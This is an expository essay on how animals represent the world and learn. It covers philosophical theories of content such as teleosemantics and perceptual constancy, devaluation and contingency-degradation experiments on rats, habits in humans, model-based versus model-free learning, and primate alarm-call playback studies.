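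The appeal to learning also seems to exclude too much. Young toads respond to wormlike movement before they have caught anything, and much of human perception may also depend on innate systems. If a state needs a history of learning before it can be about anything in particular, these systems represent nothing until the animal starts to learn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Dretske seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement by 1988.

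### Perceptual constancy

Schulte's theory relies on *perceptual constancy* and doesn't require learning. Perceptual constancy is the ability to keep track of a stable feature of an object while the stimulation from it changes. A sheet of paper looks white both in sunlight and in a dim room, though it sends far more light to the eye in sunlight. Toads have constancy for size. In an example of Schulte's that Balthazar quotes, an object 1 cm high casts an image 2 degrees high when it is far from the toad and 32 degrees high when it is very close. (These angles correspond to distances of about 29 cm and just under 2 cm.) The toad's T5(2) cells fire in both cases. Schulte argues that no single retinal pattern is present every time the cells fire normally, so the object itself is the only normal cause left.

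He adds two conditions. Under his *naturalness* condition, a state is about the most natural of its normal causes, meaning the one that is least like a string of alternatives joined by "or". This rules out the suggestion that the firing is about "a patch of 2 degrees, or of 3 degrees, or of 4 degrees", and so on. Under his *immediacy* condition, if two causes are equally natural, the state is about the one that comes later in the causal chain. In the case of the insects that turn red, the toad's state is therefore about a red speck and not about potassium.

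Garson objects that constancy is only one way for many inputs to produce one state. Schulte's argument for constancy is the same as Dretske's argument for the general case, so Schulte has given no reason to leave out other arrangements, such as a state that either the sight or the sound of a snake can produce. Garson expects the reply that Schulte is discussing only perception, and answers that a more general theory is better. That is a reason to prefer Dretske's theory if that theory works, but it does not show that Schulte's is false.

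Garson also thinks the naturalness condition is ad hoc, because it simply stipulates the result Schulte wants. The condition does need some independent support. However, Artiga, discussing a different example, points out that philosophers in general need a way to separate natural properties from artificial ones such as "being a mosquito or a flying pig", so we shouldn't expect a theory of content to solve that problem. If he is right, Schulte can use whatever solution works elsewhere.

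Garson's remaining objection is that immediacy has nothing to do with distality. The redness and the potassium both belong to the insect, so choosing between them means choosing between properties, not objects. He is right about the insect, but when a dog smells a fox, the odour in the air and the fox are two things at different distances. A theory of content has to specify which of them the dog's state is about.

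In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, his reply to Garson, Schulte (2022) argues that Garson's criticisms are mistaken and that Dretske's approach is not viable. He raises one empirical problem for that approach and another about response functions that change. A problem of the second sort can arise if a mechanism gains a new function each time it learns a cue. At any given moment, the mechanism then has the function of responding to its current list of cues, which is the content Dretske was trying to avoid.

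Balthazar raises a more serious difficulty for Schulte by asking how constancy works. If a white surface that reflects all light and a grey one that reflects half filled an animal's view, they would send 6 and 3 units to the eye in light of intensity 6. If the light dimmed to 3, they would send 3 and 1.5. A simple visual system could keep the first surface looking white by treating the brightest patch in view as white, which would give it a limited form of colour constancy. But whenever the system correctly produces its "white" state, the incoming light is always brighter from one patch than from the other. By Schulte's own reasoning, that feature of the light is as good a candidate for the state's content as the white surface.

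The system will also make mistakes. Suppose light of intensity 3 falls on the white surface and light of intensity 9 on the grey one. The white surface now sends 3 units to the eye and the grey one sends 4.5. The grey surface looks white because the state tracks the brightest patch, even when that patch is not the white surface.

Schulte could reply that being white is a more natural property than being the brightest patch, since being brightest is a relation between patches. Balthazar answers that relations can be perfectly natural, as distance is, and that the colours of surfaces often depend on relations too, since an electron in a pigment absorbs light only if the light's energy matches the gap between two of the electron's possible energy levels. We could instead describe the surface by the share of light it reflects, but very different physical structures can reflect the same share,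 so that property may really be a list of different physical properties. These are fair objections to the claim that the distal property is *obviously* more natural, but they don't show that it is less natural.

Balthazar's difficulty arises whenever an internal state depends on the inputs a system has received, because some description of those inputs, however complicated, will fit the state perfectly. This is true of a toad, a chimpanzee that watches where a rival is looking, and a trained neural network. Constancy and learning can make the description longer and less natural, but they can't eliminate it. We therefore need something besides a closer match to show that the state is about the distal object.

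### What supernormal stimuli show

Animals' errors also provide evidence. A *supernormal stimulus* is an artificial stimulus that produces a stronger response than the natural object does. Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck reported the best-known example in 1950. Newly hatched herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at a parent's bill, which is yellow with a red spot near the tip. In the experiment, the chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with three white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head.

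Carel ten Cate and colleagues later corrected the published account of a related experiment, in which Tinbergen varied the colour of the spot. In his original data, a black spot drew more pecks than a red one. Tinbergen suspected that the chicks had got used to the red-spotted model, because he had shown it much more often than the others. He adjusted the figures after a further test, and later accounts presented the adjusted figures as the original results. Ten Cate and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2009 with a better design, and the chicks did prefer red. The correction doesn't affect the result with the rod.

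The chicks' responses to the rod show that they respond to redness, thinness and contrast, and most strongly to a combination no parent has. Natural selection could not correct this because the chicks' ancestors did not encounter red rods in their nests. If the chick's state is about a parent's bill, the chick mistakes the rod for a bill, but if the state is about a thin, red thing with strong contrast, there is no error. The rod is an object in front of the chick, just as a bill is, so the experiment gives evidence about the property but does not help solve the distality problem.

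A better test for distality would use objects of different sizes that cast images of the same size. A 10 cm strip casts the same size image as a 1 cm strip at a tenth of the distance. If a toad hunts the small strip and ignores the large one, its response doesn't depend on image size alone. A critic can always add the toad's distance cues to the description of the proximal stimulus, but each such test makes that description more complicated.

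### What selection adds and what it leaves open

Natural selection gives a further reason to prefer the worm to the patch, since it favours a mechanism for what the mechanism achieves. The philosopher Ruth Millikan looks at whatever uses a representation, which she calls its *consumer*. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger, so the slap is about danger. In a toad, the consumer of the T5(2) cells' firing is the machinery that makes the animal turn and snap. This machinery evolved because it brought toads food, which it could do only when there was food where they snapped. Light on the retina doesn't feed a toad, so Millikan concludes that the firing is about the food.

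This argument doesn't depend on how closely the state matches its object. R can be about snakes even if three out of four alarms are false, as long as enough of the rats' ancestors escaped snakes because of the true ones. Two of the three cues are present every time R occurs, but their presence doesn't explain why leaping away helped the ancestors. Artiga accepts that Millikan's approach solves the distality problem, but he denies that it identifies which property the state attributes to its object, because a mosquito's small size, nutritional value and lack of poison all helped make catching it worthwhile.

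Millikan's approach can also give contents that seem wrong. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some of them a state caused by red things. They enjoy it, so they climb a hill each morning towards something red. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. By Millikan's reasoning, the state is about the absence of snorf. Yet if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, these kimu would run to it, and might not recognize a snorf if they saw one. Millikan accepts that the state means there are fewer snorf in that direction. Neander's theory makes the state about red, which better fits how the kimu would behave.

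The two theories also disagree about frogs and toads. Schulte, in *How Frogs See the World* (2012), tests Millikan's theory against the best scientific explanations of how frogs behave. He concludes that the content of the frog's state should include being small, dark and moving, but not being food. Collier suggests that the toad's state has both kinds of content, because "wormlike" explains how the circuit processes what reaches the eye and "prey" explains why snapping is appropriate. This is reasonable, although it means giving up the idea that each state has a single content.

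A more basic objection is to teleosemantics' reliance on history. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a chance collision of particles producing Swampman, an exact physical copy of him. Swampman talks just as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends can't tell the difference. But since Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing, standard teleosemantics implies that he has no beliefs and perceives nothing. Defenders reply that intuitions about impossible-sounding cases can mislead us about a thing's real nature, or that their theory concerns only how representation works in the actual world. Others define functions without history. The philosopher Bence Nanay, for instance, holds that a trait's function is to do whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness, which allows Swampman's states to have contents.

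Egan objects on different grounds. In her view, neuroscientists can explain how a toad recognizes prey without knowing what the cells involved evolved to do. She also thinks we can distinguish correct performance from error without appealing to evolution. Suppose a machine adds when we interpret its states as numbers. If it goes from the states for 57 and 43 to the state for 99, it has made a mistake, whatever its history.

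This gives a standard of correctness for numbers, or for patterns of light intensity in the case of vision, but not for worms. To explain how a computation helps an animal to see, Egan adds facts about the animal's normal environment. A defender of teleosemantics can ask what makes an environment normal, if not that the animal's ancestors evolved there. Egan could answer that the normal environment is the one in which the animal now succeeds. In that case we could connect the T5(2) cells to worms by watching toads feed today, without knowing about their ancestors.

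## How animals learn what a signal predicts and what an action brings

Animals can also learn to respond to signals that meant nothing to them at first. Ivan Pavlov's dogs heard a sound shortly before he fed them, and after enough repetitions they salivated at the sound alone. The sound may have come to trigger salivation directly, with the food playing no part after training. Or it may have called up an internal state that stood for food, which then made them salivate.

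Psychologists call the first *stimulus-response learning* and the second *stimulus-stimulus learning*. According to *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?*, Pavlov held a version of the second view. He thought that training connects a brain centre for the sound to a centre for the food, which already drives salivation. Training can also link a stimulus directly to a response. If a sea hare repeatedly feels a gentle touch together with a strong stimulus to its tail, the pathway from touch to movement strengthens, and the touch comes to make it withdraw its gill more strongly. *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine* describes a possibility in between, in which the sound calls up the general value of food ("something good is coming") but none of its details.

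A dog would salivate in all of these cases, so more observations of salivation won't tell them apart.

### Devaluing what a signal predicts

An experimenter can instead make the food unattractive to the animal after training, without playing the sound, and then play the sound with no food. If the sound triggers the response directly, the response should be as strong as before, because nothing has changed that link. If the sound brings the food to mind, the response should be weaker the first time the sound plays.

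In 1975, Peter Holland and Robert Rescorla paired a tone with food pellets until rats responded to the tone in anticipation. They then let some rats eat pellets until they wanted no more, and gave others pellets followed by high-speed spinning, which causes motion sickness. Both treatments weakened the response to the tone. Spinning might make any rat sluggish, so a control group got the pellets and the spinning at separate times. These rats responded to the tone more strongly than the rats that got pellets followed by spinning.

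In the same study, however, other rats had heard the tone before another signal for food instead of before food itself, which is known as second-order conditioning. Neither devaluation treatment weakened their response. This supports the interpretation of the first group's results, because a general loss of hunger or energy should have affected both groups. It also suggests that a rat can learn to respond to a sign of food without linking that sign to the food.

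The order of training seems to matter here. In *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex*, experimenters presented two neutral cues together, then paired the second with food. The rats then responded to the first cue as well, but less if food pellets had since made them ill. This is plausibly because rats can associate a new cue with the excitement that an already exciting cue produces, whereas when the other cue is neutral, they can only associate the new cue with that cue itself.

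Two further experiments make it hard to explain all of this by direct triggering. In 2007 Holland's laboratory played rats a tone while delivering sugar solution into their mouths. The experimenters later gave some of the rats the sugar solution without the tone and made them ill. When these rats next heard the tone, this time with plain water in their mouths, they gaped as rats do at a disgusting taste. They had never gaped at the tone or the sugar before, so training could not have attached gaping to the tone.

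In an earlier experiment, Holland taught rats that one sound signalled wintergreen-flavoured food and another signalled peppermint. He then played one of the sounds with no food present and made the rats ill. Afterwards they ate somewhat less of the flavour that this sound had signalled, although eating it had never made them ill. Apparently the sound had reminded the rats of the food, and they had connected the illness with it. The effect appeared after 16 to 24 pairings of sound and food but not after 40 or more, though ordinary devaluation still worked after 160. Holland suggested that a sound at first evokes much of what the food itself would, including its sensory qualities, and later evokes less.

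Devaluing a food rarely abolishes the response to its signal. In a dozen experiments from the same laboratory, rats that would eat almost none of a food still went to the food cup fairly often when they heard its signal. Long experience may also make some responses independent of the food's value. *Habits in Pavlovian learning* (2026) reports that, after long exposure, animals that had learned to prefer a flavour by tasting it with something sweet still preferred it when sated. A single animal can evidently learn in both ways, so Pavlov's original question has to be answered separately for each response.

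### Tolman on purpose

Running through a maze brings an animal food, whereas salivating does not. *Place vs. Response Learning* describes two theories of maze learning that psychologists debated in the first half of the twentieth century. Stimulus-response theorists such as Edward Thorndike and Clark Hull thought that the sights and feel of the maze come to trigger a series of turns. In Thorndike's version, reward strengthens whatever response came before it. Edward Tolman thought that rats form expectations about what leads to what.

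Tolman also thought that purpose was an observable feature of behaviour. A rat keeps trying until it reaches the food, and on later runs it takes shorter routes. For Tolman, this persistence and readiness to learn a better route made the behaviour purposive, whatever the rat's inner experience.

Tolman's best-known evidence for expectations was *latent learning*, learning that does not show in behaviour until the animal has a use for it. In 1930 he and Charles Honzik let hungry rats explore a maze for ten days without finding any food. These rats took many more wrong turns than rats that found food each day. On the eleventh day the experimenters put food at the end, and the next day these rats did about as well as the others. They must have learned a good deal about the layout while there was no food to stamp in the correct turns. Defenders of the older theory could reply that something else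 had served as a reward, such as getting out of the maze.

In 1933 Tolman ran a more direct test, and the result counted against his own view. He trained rats to go through one of two curtains to reach a food box, then placed them in the box and shocked them. If they expected their route to end in that box, they should have refused to run. Instead, he reported, each rat "dashed off gaily" into the box where it had just been shocked.

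Two years later Neal Miller got the result Tolman had wanted, by using goal boxes that the rats had to enter with different movements. But he already had a stimulus-response explanation for it. A rat running towards a box starts making small versions of its movements there, such as chewing or turning. If the shock makes the feel of those movements trigger leaping or freezing, then feeling them in the alley will interfere with running. On this account a rat can hold back after a shock without any expectation about where the alley leads. The gaping rats are stronger evidence, because the illness came after the sugar had gone and they had made no disgusted movements that training could have attached to anything.

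### Does a rat press the lever to get the food?

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine turned the dispute into two criteria. As *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* presents them, an action is goal-directed if it depends on both knowledge of what the action causes and the current value of that outcome. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, describe these as a belief and a desire. This sense of "goal-directed" is stricter than the minimal one, which covers sweating in a hot room.

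*Outcome devaluation* tests for the desire. Adams and Dickinson reported the standard experiment in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, sugar or grain, and gave them the other kind free. Then they removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one of the two kinds, until the rats refused it. Finally they put the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivered anything. Rats pressed less if their aversion was to the pellets they had worked for than if it was to the free ones.

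The experiment included free pellets because illness could reduce pressing in other ways, such as by weakening a rat or making it dislike the box where it had eaten. Both groups had been ill, and both had lost their taste for a food they had eaten in the box, so these effects should be the same for both. With the lever removed, the rats could not come to associate it with illness.

The final test takes place in *extinction*, meaning that no food arrives. If pressing still produced pellets, even a rat with no expectation of them would start to press less after getting something nasty. Without pellets, the difference between the groups has to come from what the rats learned earlier. Experimenters often follow this with a test in which the food does arrive, to check that it is no longer rewarding. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) ran both tests in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on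 the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*. Illness had left one action unchanged in extinction, but that action soon declined once it brought the sugar solution again, so the devaluation had worked.

A rat might also press less because the lever, like the tone, has become a signal for pellets and no longer attracts it. To rule this out, Dickinson and colleagues trained rats in 1996 to push a single rod one way for one food and the opposite way for another. When they devalued one food, the rats pushed less in the direction that had produced it. The rod looked the same before either push, so its attractiveness could not explain the difference.

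*Contingency degradation* tests for the belief that an action brings its outcome. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the usual procedure, in which a rat learns to press for food and the experimenter then also delivers the food when the rat has not pressed. Suppose that at first a pellet arrives with probability 0.05 in any second in which the rat presses, and never otherwise, so pressing raises the probability by 0.05. If the experimenter then delivers pellets with probability 0.05 in the other seconds as well, pressing raises it by 0.05 − 0.05 = 0. Rats press less after this change, even though presses still produce pellets as often as before and the pellets are just as good. A mechanism that strengthens any response followed by reward should keep them pressing.

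Free food could reduce pressing by filling the rat up or keeping it busy at the food cup. Experimenters therefore train two actions that bring two different foods, and give only one of the foods free. A full or busy rat should do less of both actions, so a drop in only one is evidence that the rat has learned which food depends on which action. In *Long-term effects of THC exposure on reward learning and motivated behavior*, for example, both actions kept earning their usual foods while the experimenters weakened the link between one action and its food. *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* describes running this test and devaluation on the same rats, with retraining in between and no food in either final test.

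### Habits

In this field, a *habit* is a response that a situation triggers regardless of how much the animal currently values the outcome. Rats can form one through practice alone. In 1982 Adams found that devaluing the food reduced lever pressing in rats that had made 100 rewarded presses, but not in rats that had made 500.

The schedule of rewards also matters. Perez and Dickinson compare *ratio* schedules, on which each press has a fixed chance of producing a pellet, with *interval* schedules, on which a pellet becomes available after some time has passed and the next press collects it. On a ratio schedule that rewards one press in 20 on average, a rat that doubles its pressing from 20 to 40 times a minute doubles its pellets from one to two a minute. For interval schedules, a widely accepted formula gives the rate of reward as B / (tB + a), where B is the rate of pressing, t is the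 average interval and a is a constant. With t and a both set at 1, the same doubling of effort raises the rate of reward only from 0.95 to 0.98 pellets a minute.

In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues compared rats on ratio and interval schedules, matching either the chance that each press produced food or how often food arrived. In both comparisons, devaluation reduced pressing only in the rats on the ratio schedule. Dickinson proposed that rats learn what pressing does from the correlation between how fast they press and how fast food comes. This could also explain the effect of long practice, because a rat that presses at a steady rate no longer finds out what happens when it doesn't press. It also fits the finding that rats that could choose between two levers with different rewards stayed sensitive to devaluation on an interval schedule, perhaps because working one lever gave them regular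 breaks from the other.

Producing habits in people has been much harder. In a 2009 study by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues, 31 people trained for either one day or three, pressing keys for two snacks, and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. This affected key-pressing less in those who had trained for three days. For years this was the only experiment to show that longer training produces habits in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to get the same kind of effect, with 304 participants in all.

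In the first experiment, students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Responses to the warning for that wrist fell by 74%, compared with 2% for the other wrist. The drop was not reliably smaller after 33 practice trials per signal than after two. Training also had no consistent effect in a version with unpleasant noises and up to 96 trials. In a third experiment, people earned coins, some of which then became worthless in a "stock market crash". They did equally well with signals they had seen 32 times and signals they had seen 160 times.

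The last two attempts copied Tricomi's procedure closely. In one, people who trained for a day made about 1,900 presses on average, and people who trained for three days made about 8,600. After eating their fill of one snack, the one-day group slowed down by 0.24 presses a second for that snack and sped up by 0.42 for the other. The three-day group slowed down by 0.40 and sped up by 0.44. If anything, the group that trained longer was slightly more sensitive, though the difference was not significant.

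de Wit and colleagues suggest several explanations. Their participants heard every day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more of a snack, whereas Tricomi's heard it only on the first day. Tricomi's participants were also lying in a noisy brain scanner, which may have been stressful. Or the training may have created habits that healthy people easily override. This last suggestion exposes a weakness in the test, since someone who keeps responding for a worthless outcome may have a strong habit or may just have weak control over it, and the score is the same. When people with obsessive-compulsive disorder do badly on such tests, therefore, it does not follow that they form habits unusually fast.

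Later researchers have had some success inducing habits in people. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) lists further failures to replicate Tricomi's result, then reports an experiment with a game on participants' own phones in which longer training did reduce sensitivity to devaluation. But the people who engaged most with the game, and so got the most practice and the most rewards, were more likely to stay goal-directed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that repetition alone makes habits. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) describes a task that produces inflexible responding within about an hour. The researchers had to exclude about half of the participants in one version and 30% in another, and nobody has yet shown that performance on the task matches people's habits in daily life.

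### Stored and computed values

Computer scientists who study learning from reward draw a similar distinction. A *model-free* learner stores one number for each action, its average payoff so far, and adjusts it after each attempt:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward received − old value)

A *model-based* learner stores what each action leads to and works out the action's value when it has to choose:

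value of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the action) × (present worth of the outcome)

Suppose pressing a lever brings a pellet with probability 0.6 and sugar water with probability 0.2, while pulling a chain brings sugar water with probability 0.6. Each reward is worth 10. The computed value of pressing is 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 8, and the computed value of pulling is 0.6 × 10 = 6. After long training, the stored values will also be about 8 and 6, so the learner that computes values and the learner that stores them will both press.

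Now an illness makes pellets worth −5. The computed value of pressing becomes 0.6 × (−5) + 0.2 × 10 = −1, and the model-based learner switches to the chain without trying the lever again. The model-free learner's stored value of pressing is still 8, because nothing has updated it. If the learning rate is 0.1 and presses bring nothing, as in extinction, the stored value falls to 7.2, then 6.48, then 5.83, and the model-free learner prefers the chain only after that third press. If each press brought a pellet, the value would fall below 6 after two presses. This is why experimenters withhold the food, keep the final test short and compare groups.

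Contingency degradation separates the two learners less clearly. If a model-free learner also stores a value for doing nothing, free pellets will raise that value, and the learner may stop pressing for that reason. But this should affect the lever and the chain alike, which gives experimenters another reason to use two foods.

The formula for computed values takes the present worth of each outcome as given, but rats may have to learn it. Balleine and Dickinson found in 1991 that one bout of illness after drinking sugar solution reduced lever pressing in extinction only if the rats had tasted the solution again before the test. Rescorla then found a reduction without the second taste. Balleine and colleagues explained the disagreement by training rats to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Illness reduced the action closest to the reward even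 without another taste, but reduced the earlier action only in rats that had tasted the solution again. In the example, the worth of 10 may itself be a stored number that stays out of date until the animal next tastes the outcome.

The evidence supports at most half of the view that habits rely on stored values and goal-directed actions on computed ones. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies in which people who relied more on model-based learning in a separate task were also more sensitive to devaluation, while model-free learning was unrelated to it. In the phone experiment, however, model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behaviour, and model-based learning was associated with neither goal-directed behaviour nor habits. The comparison of ratio and interval schedules is also hard to reconcile with this view, because rats whose presses were equally likely to be rewarded differed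 in whether devaluation affected them.

### Chicks in the looking-glass room

A chick that runs to a food dish seems to be acting to get food. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested 40 young chicks in a narrow alley where the food cup moved whenever the chick did. For half of them, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as far. If a chick 7.6 cm from the cup ran 7.6 cm towards it, the cup moved 15.2 cm away, doubling the gap. If the chick instead walked 7.6 cm away from the cup, the cup followed it for 15.2 cm and caught up. For the other chicks, the cup moved in the same direction but only half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking further than usual.

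Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days. When the cup moved together with the chick's whole visible surroundings, the chicks that had to walk away succeeded in 22% of trials, and the others in 94%. When only the cup moved, the figures were 35% and 99%. The chicks that had to walk away kept chasing the cup, driving it away, and some ran so fast that they slipped and fell. When Hershberger switched the apparatus off, these chicks reached the cup in nearly every trial, so their failures were not due to weakness or a lack of interest in food.

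This is a harsher version of contingency degradation, because approaching the food drove it away rather than simply having no effect. If the chicks had approached because they knew that approaching brings food closer, a hundred trials should have changed their behaviour. Dickinson and others have therefore treated the experiment as a warning that behaviour can look goal-directed and still fail the first of the two criteria. Hershberger thought instead that a chick controls what it sees, by making the image of the cup grow, and that its legs automatically do whatever normally has this effect. On this view, which is a kind of feedback theory of purpose, the chicks had a goal all along, and the apparatus had reversed the feedback they needed to reach it.

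The chicks' failure also doesn't prove that they learned nothing. People who know how to reverse a trailer still turn the wheel the wrong way. When only the cup moved, nearly every chick did well for a time before getting worse, and some would walk away from the cup, pecking at the wall, then turn and lunge at the cup. One chick in the other condition managed to ignore the cup. It sidestepped along the alley with its head up until it was opposite a piece of shiny tape above the cup, then looked down and ate. It succeeded in 54 of its last 60 trials. The experiment shows that knowledge of where running leads doesn't control a chick's tendency to run straight at food, even if the chick has some of that knowledge.

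### What a rat that passes both tests might lack

A rat that passes both tests must have some internal state that is specific to one food, has become linked to one action, and can affect that action when the food is absent. This is the kind of evidence a realist about representation wants, but it does not solve the distality problem. Illness gives a rat an aversion to a taste, so a rat that pressed to get a certain taste in its mouth would pass as easily as one that pressed to get a pellet.

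The tests also do not establish that the rat represents the food as a goal, meaning an outcome it is trying to bring about. Starting to press might make the rat think of the pellet, which now disgusts it, and that thought might stop the movement. Such a rat would press less after devaluation because predicting the pellet stopped a movement that something else had started. The rat would not have set the pellet as a target and looked for a way to get it.

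Papineau's *Human Minds* discusses a related dispute about an experiment by Dickinson. Hungry rats learned that pressing a lever brought dry pellets and that pulling a chain brought sugar solution. When the rats were thirsty instead of hungry, they did not favour the chain at first. They favoured the chain once they had drunk the solution elsewhere while thirsty, although pulling it had never quenched their thirst. Dickinson concluded that the rats had combined the information that the chain brings the solution with the information that the solution quenches thirst. He also concluded that they must store such information in something like sentences.

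Papineau agrees that the rats made an inference but thinks two dispositions are enough to explain it. During training, the rats came to want the solution for itself and to pull the chain whenever they wanted it. Drinking it while thirsty then made them want it whenever they were thirsty. Together, the two dispositions make a thirsty rat pull the chain without using any sentence-like information. Both accounts fit the experiment, but they might differ on what a rat could learn by watching. On Papineau's account, the rat itself has to perform the action and enjoy the reward, whereas sentence-like information about the chain could in principle come from seeing another rat pull it.

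The two criteria also differ from Bennett's unity condition. A rat that has only ever pressed one lever in one box can meet both criteria, even though a single kind of input and a single kind of movement cover everything it does there. An animal with a dozen inherited ways of getting food could meet Bennett's condition even if it would keep using each one after the food had become worthless.

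## Calls, numerals and pretend objects: responding to what a sign stands for

A tone reminds a rat of food only because an experimenter has made food follow it. Animals also respond to signs that other animals or people produce, such as alarm calls, written numerals and mimed actions. An experimenter can test what they are responding to by changing the sign while keeping what it stands for the same, or doing the reverse, and seeing which change affects the response. Someone who has run out of a building after a shout of "Fire!" isn't surprised to smell smoke a minute later. The shout and the smell share no physical quality, so her lack of surprise must depend on what both indicate.

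### Alarm calls

Vervet monkeys in East Africa give one alarm call for leopards, another for eagles and a third for snakes. In 1980 Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler reported playing recordings of these calls to vervets with no predator present. According to Withrington's *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*, the leopard call made the monkeys run into the trees, the eagle call made them look up and move into cover, and the snake call made them look down and search the vegetation, often standing on their hind legs.

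The calls could still be direct triggers, with one sound setting off climbing and another setting off a look at the sky. *Linguistic prerequisites in the primate lineage* (Zuberbühler, 2005) raises this possibility by comparing the calls with the dances that direct honeybees to distant food. Bees that follow a dance may be responding only to its physical features, and some primates may do something similar. *Interspecies semantic communication in two forest primates*, also by Zuberbühler, cites an experiment in which captive ring-tailed lemurs heard the alarm call that sifakas, another kind of lemur, give for birds of prey. The ring-tailed lemurs looked up at the sky, although they had never heard the call and so could not have learned what it stood for. Perhaps it shares some acoustic feature with their own call.

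In *Conceptual semantics in a nonhuman primate*, Zuberbühler, Cheney and Seyfarth (1999) tested the direct-trigger explanation on wild Diana monkeys in West Africa. Females respond to a leopard's growls with one alarm call and to a crowned eagle's shrieks with another. They respond in the same two ways to males' leopard and eagle alarm calls, which sound different from their own. However, if they hear growls again from the same place a few minutes later, they hardly call. Zuberbühler argues that more calling would bring little benefit once the monkeys have warned the group and the leopard, and might attract other predators.

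The experimenters played two recordings to each group from the same hidden loudspeaker, five minutes apart. The second recording was always of a predator. When it was an eagle, the results were as follows:

| First recording | Second recording | New sound? | New predator? | Females' eagle alarms after the second recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle shrieks | Eagle shrieks | No | No | Few |
| Male's eagle alarm | Eagle shrieks | Yes | No | Few |
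| Male's leopard alarm | Eagle shrieks | Yes | Yes | Many |

The shrieks were equally new to monkeys that had heard a male's eagle alarm and those that had heard his leopard alarm. If the females had responded to sound alone, they would have called a lot in both cases, but they did so only after the leopard alarm. General tiredness can't explain the difference, because the leopard alarm had also made them call. Leopard growls gave the same pattern.

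Zuberbühler later repeated the test with the alarm calls of male Campbell's monkeys, a species that often travels with Diana monkeys. Twelve Diana groups heard the Campbell's eagle alarm and then eagle shrieks, and seven heard the leopard alarm and then the shrieks. Another 11 groups heard the leopard alarm and then leopard growls, and 12 heard the eagle alarm and then the growls. In both comparisons, Diana females gave fewer alarm calls when the earlier alarm matched the predator. The evidence is weaker for eagles, since the difference is significant on the one-sided test Zuberbühler used but would not be on a two-sided one.

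Expectation could explain these results more simply. Eagle alarms and eagle shrieks presumably often occur close together in the forest, so a monkey could learn to expect shrieks after the alarm, and an expected noise is less alarming. Zuberbühler's own account is close to this, since he writes that the monkeys used the calls to predict a predator's presence. If this reading is right, the alarm is still more than a direct trigger, because it brings something else to mind, as the sound that signalled peppermint-flavoured food did for Holland's rats. It is unclear whether the alarm brings to mind an eagle or just a shriek, which is the distality problem again. An experimenter could investigate this by playing the eagle alarm and then silently showing the monkeys a model eagle. If they had expected only a noise, the sight of the model should set off new calls.

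Another explanation is harder to dismiss. Eagle shrieks and males' eagle alarms both make females give their own eagle alarm. Perhaps a female that has just been giving one type of call is less ready to give that type again, whatever she hears. This would produce every result in the table even if the females never thought of an eagle.

An experiment that kept the alarm calls the same avoids this problem. When a disturbance poses no immediate danger, such as a falling tree, male Campbell's monkeys give two low booms before their alarm calls. Zuberbühler played Diana monkeys the same series of Campbell's alarm calls with and without two booms 25 seconds earlier. The females gave significantly fewer alarm calls when the booms came first. The booms alone had no noticeable effect on the females' calling, so the booms could not have habituated them to any call. But the booms might be a safety signal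 that weakens the response to any alarm, so the result doesn't establish that the females thought of a falling tree.

Zuberbühler also used the alarm call of the crested guinea fowl, a bird that calls at leopards and sometimes at people. Diana monkeys normally respond to this call as if a leopard were present. But groups that already had evidence of a human nearby responded differently from groups that already had evidence of a leopard, so the call alone did not determine the response.

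### Do the calls refer?

Seyfarth and his co-workers described the vervets' calls as semantic, on the grounds that they designate things in the world. Other researchers thought this made the calls sound too much like human words. Macedonia and Evans responded in 1993 by introducing the term *functional reference* (Lyn and Christopher, 2020). A call has functional reference if callers give it for a particular kind of thing and listeners respond appropriately to the call alone, whatever goes on in their minds. In 2012 Wheeler and Fischer argued that even this term is unhelpful.

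Much of the dispute concerns the callers. A person who shouts "Leopard!" usually wants others to know about the leopard. According to Cheney and Seyfarth (1996), monkeys' calls carry information, but monkeys don't call to inform anyone. Arnold and Bar-On (2020) add that we know very little about whether concepts play any part in producing calls.

Zuberbühler tested what determines Diana monkeys' choice of alarm call by playing them leopard growls and eagle shrieks from about 25 or 75 metres away, and from about 2 or 30 metres above the ground. Their choice depended on the predator and not on its distance or height, whereas ground squirrels' calls seem to depend on how close the predator is. But the growls were the only sign of the leopard and the shrieks the only sign of the eagle, so the monkeys could have been responding to the type of sound rather than to the predator it signified.

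The calls may also be less specific than early work suggested. Fischer and her co-workers, who reanalysed the original vervet recordings, warn that comparing calls from only two or three situations can make them look more specific than they are. Arnold, Pohlner and Zuberbühler report that putty-nosed monkeys gave both of their two distinct alarm calls to recorded eagle shrieks and to recorded leopard growls. Either the recordings were a poor substitute for real predators, or some primates don't have a separate call for each predator.

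Philosophers who explain content by biological function can say that a call refers even if the caller doesn't intend to inform anyone. On Millikan's view, the vervets' leopard call is about leopards because running up a tree in response to it helped listeners only when a leopard or something like it was there. Withrington adds that leopards must also be among the normal causes of the call, which prevents calls from being about things that callers can't detect. Both accounts imply that young vervets are mistaken when they give the eagle alarm for a harmless bird, as they often do.

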